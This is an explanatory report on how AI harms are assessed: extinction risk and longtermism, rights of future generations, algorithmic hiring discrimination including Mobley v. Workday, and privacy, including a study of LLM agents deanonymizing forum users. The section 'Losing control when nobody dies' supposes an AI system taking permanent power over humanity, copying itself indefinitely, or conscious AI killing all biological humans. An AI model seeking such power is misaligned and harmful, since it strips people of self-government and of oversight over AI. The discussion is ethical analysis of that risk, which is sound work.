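If a project instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the overall risk is higher. Greaves and MacAskill imagine $1 billion of AI spending that would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. With an overall risk of 20 per cent and ten billion lives a century, each $100 would be worth 0.05 lives. That is still twice as good as spending the money on mosquito nets, but far fewer than a trillion lives.

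Longtermists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at 20 per cent for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 centuries. Thorstad sees little reason to expect the risk to fall early and dramatically, since new technologies may keep bringing new dangers and nobody has explained how humanity will become wise enough to handle them. But he sets aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing other risks. This is a serious omission for anyone using his argument to decide how much to spend on AI safety.

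The risk may also be lower than Thorstad supposes. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, suggests that even a constant risk might be well below 0.1 per cent a year. Longtermists can also reply that they need only a small chance of a safe future. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 per cent after two centuries, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth at least 1.6 centuries, compared with 0.1 in the simplest model. This seems right, but it makes the case for longtermism depend again on unlikely scenarios with enormous populations.

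### Can people who never exist have rights?

Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so he has made them worse off.

Large policies change who is born. If a government changes how a country gets its energy, people take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. After two centuries, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the old policy. If the new policy then causes a disaster, it has not made victims whose lives were worth living worse off, because without it they would not have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. McMahan applies it to climate change, where there are clearly reasons to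 prevent the suffering but it is hard to name a person whom the emissions make worse off.

The rights-based conception handles this better than the comparative account, because someone can violate a person's right without leaving her worse off. People alive in two centuries will have a right to life, and people today can act in ways that lead to its violation. But that answer doesn't work for extinction, which leaves no future people to hold the right, and a right to be born would be very strange, since every childless person would violate it countless times.

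In February 2023, a group of legal experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations. The principles define future generations as those that *will* exist, which excludes the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. The experts do hold that human rights have no time limit, and they want states to regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to future people's rights. But the principles are not a treaty, so they bind no one by themselves.

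The International Court of Justice was more cautious in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges called climate change an existential threat and said states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. They used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' duties, but did not recognise enforceable rights for future people.

A lawyer can object to extinction without relying on future people, because everyone now alive has a right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. A government that knowingly let a company release an AI system with a serious chance of killing everyone would therefore arguably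 violate its citizens' rights when the system was released.

Extinction would get the highest possible score for scale, scope and irremediability, the UN's criteria of severity, so a rights-based assessment need not overlook it. But a war that killed 99 per cent of people would score almost as high. The criteria cover the deaths of living people and do little to explain why Parfit thought the last 1 per cent so important.

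### What does justice require between generations?

A test of inequality can fail to count extinction as a harm, because when everyone is dead nobody is better off than anyone else. In an extreme case of levelling down, a strict egalitarian might even prefer a war that kills everyone to one that spares 1 per cent of people, because the survivors would be far better off than the victims.

Extinction would not harm everyone equally. If everyone died on the same day, a baby might lose 80 years of life and her great-grandmother five. A prioritarian who compares whole lives would give extra weight to the baby, because she has had the least. The situation may also be unfair before anybody dies, if a few investors expect to profit from a dangerous system while the whole world shares the risk.

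Rules that favour the worst off can give implausible results when an outcome means that some people never exist. Parfit imagined that every nation except France dies out and that the French become much worse off as a result, though still better off than the poorest nation would have been. This future is better under a rule that considers only the worst-off group, because its worst-off group is the French. Parfit concluded that nobody should use such a rule to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

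In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls treated justice between generations separately, arguing that the difference principle can't determine how much a generation should save because later generations can do nothing for earlier, poorer ones. He imagined people choosing a savings principle without knowing which generation they belong to. In later work, he had them choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. The resulting just savings principle requires each generation to maintain just institutions and pass on enough capital, knowledge and culture for its successors to sustain those institutions. Once the institutions are secure, a generation need not make its successors richer.

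It is unclear whether this principle forbids extinction, because it states what a generation owes its successors, and a last generation has none. A Rawlsian could reply that just institutions can't survive without people to run them. But the people in Rawls's thought experiment know that they exist at some time, so none of them has a reason to speak for people who will never exist. Parfit rejects this kind of imagined agreement as a way to decide how many people there should be.

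### What the living would lose

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people already alive have a stake in whether later generations exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. In another case, everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks many activities would then seem pointless to people. A scientist might stop looking for a cancer cure that was still decades away, and people might even lose interest in writing novels or keeping up traditions.

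If he is right, Glover's pill could hardly make everyone alive happier. Growiec and Prettner give a related economic reason. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but children offer no protection against human extinction.

Scheffler's account explains why infertility would harm the living without giving any claim to people who never exist. But it rests on a guess about human psychology, and it works less well for a sudden, unforeseen extinction, because nobody would have time to despair.

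Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, considers four possible objections to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017): it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because a contractualist objection has to come from someone the act affects. It seems to follow that extinction would wrong nobody if everyone freely chose not to have children and no one minded. But a developer who recklessly released an AI system that killed everyone would wrong each of the victims.

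Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism itself prevents merely possible people from having a claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek would then need to explain why a childless couple may ignore such claims. In her argument about the donor and the dying patients, Curran avoids this dispute by assuming the number of future people is fixed.

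### Losing control when nobody dies

An AI system, or a dictator who controlled one, might take permanent power over humanity but leave everyone alive. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk if it drastically and permanently reduces what humanity could become. Greaves and MacAskill think such a regime could last as long as civilisation, because an AI ruler could copy itself indefinitely and would never age.

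Greaves and MacAskill regard the danger of a takeover as a better basis for longtermism than extinction, because it does not depend on whether creating happy people is good. The future population will be large with or without a takeover, but a takeover would affect how well it lives. On some person-affecting views, a takeover would still not harm later generations, because it would also change who is born. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes those views implausible.

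Adding up welfare might show no loss if the ruler kept everyone content, as in the earlier example of a company that takes over a country. The result also depends on who counts as human. Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants with a similar moral status, even digital ones. If conscious AI systems qualified, they could kill every biological human and then live most of the 10⁴⁵ lives in the largest scenario, and the total would hardly change. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns notes that philosophers use the word in many ways and don't agree on its meaning.

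A human-rights lawyer would still object that everyone had been denied the right to take part in government, this time with no possible remedy. Each new generation would be living people who hold that right, so the problem of the unborn would not arise. The duty-bearer is harder to identify, because human-rights law places no duties on AI systems. The states that failed to prevent the takeover would have breached their duty to protect people, but they might no longer have the power to remedy the breach.

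Under Finneron-Burns's approach, living people could object to any suffering the takeover caused them. On Scheffler's account, much of people's work would still have a point, because there would still be patients to cure and readers to write for, though people working for political change would lose their reason for doing it.

A distributive assessor would readily object to a dictator with absolute power. If an AI system ruled everyone alike, humans might be equal to one another, but all of them would fall below the minimum for one item on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, control over one's environment. This outcome violates the just savings principle more clearly than extinction does, because later generations would exist. They might inherit enormous wealth, but Rawls thought that each generation owes the next a just society above all.

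## Is algorithmic discrimination inefficient, unfair or a violation of rights?

AI systems already help to decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Economists, lawyers and fairness researchers all object when these systems treat some groups worse than others, but for different reasons, so a system that one of them condemns can seem acceptable to another.

### When discrimination pays

The American economist Gary Becker, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), treated prejudice as a taste. An employer who dislikes a group acts as if hiring its members cost him more than their wages, so he turns away people who would have made him money. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. A competitor without the prejudice can hire those people and undercut him, so competition should gradually reduce the discrimination.

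Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) described statistical discrimination, which can occur without any dislike of a group. An employer can't directly observe how well an applicant will work, and a test gives him only partial information. If one group does better on average, he can improve his guess by taking group membership into account.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a company, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B could do the job well. The company's test is passed by 80 per cent of those who could and 30 per cent of those who couldn't. A good hire earns the company $30,000 a year after wages and a bad one loses it $70,000, so hiring someone pays only if their chance of being good exceeds 70 per cent. Of the 60 people in group A who pass, 48 are good, or 80 per cent. Of the 50 in group B who pass, 32 are good, or 64 per cent.

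| Policy | Good hires | Bad hires | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone who passes | 80 | 30 | $300,000 |
| Hire only those in group A who pass | 48 | 12 | $600,000 |
| Use a perfect test and ignore groups | 100 | 0 | $3,000,000 |

The company doubles its profit by using group membership, but it turns away 32 people who passed the test and would have done the job well. If group B were as able as group A, the same refusal would cost the company $600,000 a year, as Becker's theory predicts.

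Total welfare, unlike profit, includes the losses of the 50 people in group B who passed. If the job is worth $2,000 a year more to each of them than their next best one, they lose $100,000 a year in total. That is less than the company gains, so the policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If the difference is more than $6,000 each, the policy fails, but the company has no reason to find out how large the difference is.

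Arrow added that employers' beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If people in group B learn that passing the test won't get them hired, fewer will train for the job, and the group's average will stay low. Society then loses the work they would have done, but no single employer can change this by ignoring the statistics.

Software can discriminate in either way, depending on what its developers train it to predict. A model trained to copy a prejudiced manager's past choices will repeat his expensive mistakes, while one trained to predict performance may discriminate statistically. Removing race from the data helps little if an applicant's address or college reveals it.

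### Why accuracy is not always a defence

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination can be justified only in narrow circumstances, with age the main exception to this limit.

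The American terms, disparate treatment and disparate impact, roughly match the European ones, but disparate treatment requires a discriminatory motive, while a European claimant can prove direct discrimination without one. This could matter for AI, since a model might mark someone down for her race even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

US and EU courts have ruled against using generalisations about men and women even when they are accurate. The Los Angeles water department made women pay about 15 per cent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted the statistics but held that the law protects individuals, and many women die young. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge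 men and women different premiums. That ruling also ended car insurance discounts for young women, who tend to have fewer accidents than young men.

If groups A and B are races or sexes, the company's second policy is therefore unlawful, however well it predicts. Its first policy is probably lawful, although only 50 per cent of group B pass, compared with 60 per cent of group A. Under US guidelines from 1978, a group's pass rate is generally evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and group B's rate is about 83 per cent of group A's.

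The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or an intelligence test, which kept out Black applicants disproportionately and had little to do with the work. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a claim today under Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination:

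1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Under US disparate-impact law, a model's accuracy can help an employer show business necessity, but the employer can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. AI developers may be especially vulnerable to this challenge, because they can often train many models that predict about equally well but affect groups differently. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have to search for the less discriminatory ones. This requirement would be hard to oppose on efficiency grounds if the search costs companies little.

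### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American test of how these rules apply to AI is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software handles job applications for other employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none, with some rejections arriving within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim continue, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

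Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. According to the law firm Akin Gump in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge answered that Workday is not an employment agency but may be the employers' "agent" if they delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. Applicants can then sue one software company instead of hundreds of employers.

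In May 2025 the judge provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes them all as having to compete "on unequal footing". They differ in their qualifications and how often employers rejected them, but the judge thought a court could still examine the software's effect on all of them together. This is close to the rights-based conception because the alleged wrong includes the unfair contest itself, not only the lost job.

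The claimants won more rulings in 2026. In March, the judge held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026), and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that point (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In June, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there. One claimant may also argue that such tools infer poor health from employment gaps, such as medical leave, and screen people out for it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

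The applicants also suffered a serious setback in May, when a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The ruling gives companies a reason to run such tests through their lawyers and deprives applicants of perhaps the best evidence of a disparity.

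On 14 September 2026 the claimants asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that the claimants' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. It also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

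The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Most applications fail whether or not the features are on, so the evidence needed is whether older people failed more often where they were on, and a list of rejections doesn't show that. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools put anyone at a disadvantage.

### US federal policy since April 2025

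The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, backed Mobley earlier in the case, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). It would be unlikely to do so now, because on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, reports that the order told agencies to give such cases low priority and to ask courts to lift earlier settlements based on disparate impact.

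An executive order does not generally change the law, as Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* points out, so the agencies have been changing their own rules and practices:

- In September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, the law firm Dorsey (2025) reports.
- In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Transportation and Labor Departments followed in June and July 2026.
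- In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its disparate-impact rules, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.
- In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule ending its use of disparate impact in lending cases, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

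The Office of Legal Counsel gave the administration's fullest argument on 9 June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The office would therefore allow liability only where unequal results suggest intentional discrimination, and would accept any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose.

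Requiring signs of intent goes too far as a response to the reasonable worry about pressure on employers. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court held that good intentions do not excuse a practice with discriminatory effects, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The requirement would also exclude most discrimination by software, which usually arises because nobody checked for it.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that Title VII still contains the three-step test and that private claimants can still use it, along with state and local laws. Connecticut has moved in the opposite direction, barring employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

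Private claimants may have less guidance and data to rely on, though. In July the EEOC voted to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their workers (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in the autumn the agency sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. If both proposals take effect, employers will have no official threshold for a worrying gap, and the public will have less data for finding such gaps.

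### The health algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that a large US hospital used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The software gave each patient a risk score without using race, and patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the extra help.

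The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to compare the health of people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. They then simulated moving places from healthier white patients to sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

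The software used predicted cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have approved the software.

A welfare economist should still object, because the programme was meant to improve health and sent help to people who needed it less. She would want to enrol whoever would benefit most, though, and they may not be the sickest. A lawyer would have had more difficulty objecting, because the software didn't use race and so there was no obvious disparate treatment. The Supreme Court also held in 2001 that private people can't sue under Title VI over unintentional effects. The problem was easiest to see with the distributive approach, which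 looks at how ill people were when the hospital passed them over.

The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the algorithm's target from cost alone to a combination of cost and health, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent. The new version still didn't use race, so it avoided the dilemma in the New Haven firefighters case.

Later research suggests that leaving race out of a model isn't always best for the disadvantaged group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested models of colorectal cancer risk on records of 77,836 adults. Family history predicted cancer less well for Black participants, possibly because their records were less complete. A model without race underestimated their risk. Including race made the model more accurate and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening. A rule against using race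 at all would protect formal equality here, but it could harm Black patients' health.

### Audits of language models

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, varying the applicants' apparent race and sex. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar white men. If an employer hired everyone above a set score, otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired would differ by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

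Whether that gap is large depends on the rule. Under the four-fifths rule, a 3-point gap is well above the threshold if an employer accepts 50 per cent of one group and 47 per cent of another, a ratio of 94 per cent, but below it if the rates are 10 and 7 per cent, a ratio of 70 per cent. On the welfare test, the number of applicants matters more. The claimants say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024. A 1-point gap across even a million people would change the result for about 10,000 of them.

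*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that language models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 per cent in interview rates, when given realistic details such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably fix this, but altering their internal representations of race and sex cut the gaps to below 2.5 per cent.

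In lending, by contrast, telling language models to avoid bias nearly eliminated a racial gap in approvals. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave the models real US mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. Without the instruction, Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. An employer therefore can't assume that a fix that worked in lending will work on its own system.

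When researchers randomly assign race to applications with identical qualifications, a hiring model that responds to race is probably not finding better workers. To an economist, this looks more like Becker's taste-based discrimination than Phelps's statistical discrimination. Legally, it makes no difference which group the model favours, because white applicants and men can sue too. A prioritarian would care more about a bias against people who are already worse off.

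### Gaps in each approach

A selection process can wrong a person even when groups fare equally overall. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that 54 per cent of Black candidates and about 80 per cent of white candidates passed. It then promoted 22.9 per cent of the Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of the white candidates. An auditor who compared only the promotions would have found no harm to Black candidates. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because an employer cannot excuse unfair treatment of some members of a group by showing that the group did well overall.

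Lawyers have a different blind spot because discrimination law covers only listed characteristics. Sandra Wachter (2022) notes that algorithms can sort people into groups that no legislator thought of, such as dog owners or users of a certain web browser. Being poor is usually not a protected characteristic either. US law gives people with criminal records little protection as a group, although screening them out can have a disparate impact by race. The EEOC published guidance on such screening in 2012 but withdrew it in October 2026, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). A prioritarian can count these people's losses whether or not they have a listed characteristic.

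The remedies also differ. In the hiring example, an economist would spend money on a better test, since a perfect one would raise profit from $300,000 to $3 million and get every able person in group B a job. But this would not help the 32 people the company turned away until such a test existed. A fairness researcher might suggest a lower pass mark for group B, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to set different pass marks by race or sex. Hiring fewer people from group A would also narrow the gap, but it would make group A worse off without helping anyone in group B.

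A court would order the company to stop using group membership, and could award compensation. But it could not identify the 32 good workers among the 50 who passed, because the test results don't distinguish them from the other 18. On the comparative account of harm, those 18 have lost a job they would have done badly. On the rights-based conception, all 50 have the same complaint, because the company rejected them all for belonging to group B.

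## What is lost when AI invades privacy?

Unlike someone denied a job because of their race, someone whose messages an AI system reads may carry on as before, perhaps without ever finding out. Many lawyers, especially in Europe, think privacy protects a person's dignity, so they can see reading the messages as a harm in itself. Economists more often treat privacy as a means to other things, and look for a later loss such as identity theft.

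### Privacy as dignity

In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis worried about gossip columns and new cameras. When people had to sit for a portrait, a court could treat the sitting as an agreement and stop the photographer from selling extra copies. But a stranger with a portable camera had made no such agreement, so Warren and Brandeis wanted a right that people could enforce against anyone.

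Warren and Brandeis found a legal basis for a right to privacy in old cases about letters and diaries. If a man notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife, the note has no literary or commercial value, but they argued that courts would still stop a stranger from publishing it. They concluded that the courts were protecting an "inviolate personality" rather than property. Under this right, a publisher is liable even if the facts are true and he meant no harm, and the victim can recover damages for hurt feelings alone. But she loses the right once she publishes the facts herself. It is also mainly a right against publication, so a company whose software analysed a million diaries and published none would largely escape it.

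Under European law, taking or inferring someone's personal data can violate their rights even if nothing more is done with it. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a separate right to the protection of personal data. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of a boy who had been acquitted and a man whose case had been dropped. The European Court of Human Rights held that storing such data interferes with private life whatever the police later do with it, and that this interference was disproportionate. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the special protection for sensitive data, such as sexual orientation, also applies when such facts can only be inferred, for instance from the name of an official's partner. To get compensation under the GDPR, however, a claimant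 must still prove damage.

In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, Whitman (2004) argues that continental Europeans mostly want control over their public image, while Americans mostly want the state to stay out of their homes. Europeans he met were angry that American merchants can see the credit history of customers who have never defaulted. Americans are astonished that European governments can reject the name parents choose for a baby. One study he cites found that French and German authorities tapped telephones 10 to 30 times as often as American ones. Whitman stresses that the contrast is relative, since both kinds of protection exist in both places.

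His findings are awkward for people who defend privacy by appealing to a horror everyone supposedly feels. They can reply that disagreement about where the boundary lies doesn't prove there is none. Still, a German might consider an advertiser's secret profile worse than a police wiretap, while an American might think the opposite.

### Privacy as information with a price

The American legal scholar Richard Posner (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, assumes that people want privacy only as a means to other things. For example, a worker hides a serious illness from his employer, or a man hides his infertility from his fiancée. Posner compares them to a seller who conceals a defect in his goods, and sees no economic reason for the law to help them hide such facts.

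The economist George Stigler made a similar argument in a paper for the conference volume *The Law and Economics of Privacy* (1980). If lenders can't see credit histories, reliable borrowers pay for unreliable ones. Suppose a lender gives $1,000 each to 100 people, ten of whom will repay nothing. Ignoring interest, the other 90 must repay about $1,111 each for the lender to break even. If the lender could identify the ten and refuse them, the 90 would repay only $1,000 each. Secrecy here only moves money from the 90 to the ten, but it becomes inefficient if the higher price stops reliable people from borrowing.

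Posner makes an exception for eavesdropping. If people know that others may be listening, they speak more guardedly, so the eavesdroppers learn little and everyone communicates less well. This economic argument against constant monitoring doesn't depend on an appeal to dignity.

*The Economics of Privacy* (Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman, 2016) surveys later research and reaches a more mixed conclusion, that protecting privacy sometimes raises total welfare and sometimes lowers it. Disclosure can help everyone, as when search records give early warning of an epidemic, but it can also expose people to blackmail or identity theft. The paper also accepts that many people value privacy in itself, and that consumers rarely know what will happen to their data.

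Price discrimination is a less obvious harm on this account. If a shop uses software to work out that a customer would pay $90 for a $60 coat and charges her $90, she loses $30 and the shop gains $30, so the total is unchanged. An economist who only adds up gains and losses would object only if the practice also drove away buyers or made people waste time hiding what they can afford.

### When one person's data reveal another's

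*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how a market in data can make people worse off even when every seller agrees to the price, because one person's data reveal facts about others.

Suppose a platform wants to predict what two sisters will buy. Knowing everything relevant about either sister would be worth $100 to the platform, but she would value the privacy she lost at $200. Both amounts are proportional to how much the platform learns. Each sister's data would remove half of the platform's uncertainty about her and, because their tastes are similar (a correlation of about 0.9), 40 per cent of its uncertainty about the other. The table applies the paper's formulas to one sister's decision.

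| | The other sister keeps her data | The other sister sells |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform knows about her anyway | 0% | 40% |
| What her own data would add | 50% | 22.5% |
| Lowest price she would accept | $100 | $45 |

If each expects the other to sell, the platform can buy both sets of data for $90. It then knows 62.5 per cent of what there is to know about each sister. That information is worth $125 to the platform in total, so it makes a profit of $35. Each sister has given up $125 worth of privacy for $45 and is $80 worse off. Together, the platform and the sisters are $125 worse off.

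Neither sister could have avoided this by refusing alone, because she would still have lost $80 worth of privacy through the other's data and been paid nothing. Both would be better off if they refused together, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can bring about the outcome it prefers. If the sisters had nothing in common, the platform would not buy their data, because it would have to pay $100 for data worth $50 to it.

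The loss can also fall on someone who never sells her data. If one sister values her privacy at only $50, she will sell her data for $25. If the other values hers at $1,000, the platform won't pay her price, but it still learns 40 per cent of her information from her sister's data. She loses $400 worth of privacy and receives nothing.

Large-scale data collection can therefore count as a harm under the aggregate-welfare conception too. Acemoglu and colleagues find that closing the data market raises total welfare when the losses to people who value privacy highly exceed the gains from everyone else's data. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem. The researchers suggest taxing data sales, or using an intermediary to remove from each person's data whatever reveals something about others.

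An earlier version, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2019), gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The firm used data from 270,000 people who had installed a personality app on Facebook to obtain information about more than 50 million users, or roughly 185 for each person who installed it.

### What is privacy worth to people?

In the sisters' example, whether selling the data lowers total welfare depends on the $200. If each sister had valued her privacy at less than $100, the sale would have raised total welfare. An economist therefore needs to know how much people value privacy, but researchers get very different answers in experiments depending on how they ask.

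Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein (2013) gave each shopper one of two gift cards and offered to swap it for the other. The $10 card was anonymous, while the $12 card let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Of the people who started with the anonymous card, 52 per cent kept it, but only about 10 per cent of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

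Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein (2019) found a larger gap in a survey of Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private, but would demand $80 a month to give a company access to it.

Suppose each person's data are worth $30 a month to a company, and everyone resembles the median respondent. If the company may use the data unless people pay it to stop, each person will offer $5, and collection seems efficient. If the company must buy permission, each person will ask for $80, and collection seems wasteful. The Kaldor-Hicks test gives opposite results depending on who controls the data at the start, so an economist can't use these prices to decide who should control the data.

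People may demand more money to give up their data than they would pay to keep it private, because they dislike losing what they already have or because their income limits what they can pay. Prices in a real data market may also be misleading, because people who think companies already know everything about them have little reason to demand a higher price.

### What language models can work out

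*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) explains that language models threaten privacy in two ways. They can memorise rare passages from their training data and repeat them, and they can infer sensitive facts from clues in ordinary text. Deleting names from the training data does little to prevent these inferences.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether models can identify the people behind pseudonyms in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent with web access to find the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50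 to $6 per correct identification.

The researchers also tested the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seems to have identified nine, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

These users were probably easier to find than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide. In a harder test, a related system had to link the same Reddit users' activity across different film forums. It found only 2.8 per cent of the matches when the researchers required 99 per cent of its answers to be correct. A careful whistleblower may therefore still be fairly safe. But the agent relied on the same clues as a skilled human investigator, and the main change is that it can do for a few dollars a search that once took hours.

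Warren and Brandeis might not have objected, since each user had published the clues herself. On the European view, she published her words but not her identity, and a company that works out her identity needs a justification. Posner might be glad to see a swindler unmasked, but his point about eavesdropping also applies here. If people expect strangers to identify them, some will stop asking online about an illness or a violent husband. An employer who used such an agent to find out who wrote a complaint would also accuse the wrong person about one time in ten, even if the agent worked as well as it did on Hacker News.

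### Who is under surveillance?

Poor people often have less choice about surveillance. The Dutch government used SyRI, its system for detecting benefit fraud, in poorer neighbourhoods. In Britain, a 2025 law lets the government require banks to check the accounts of people on certain means-tested benefits. The Home Office put GPS tags on migrants in a pilot covering up to 600 people. In March 2024 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive the tags were. Later that year Italy's regulator fined the food delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly for tracking riders' locations when they were not working.

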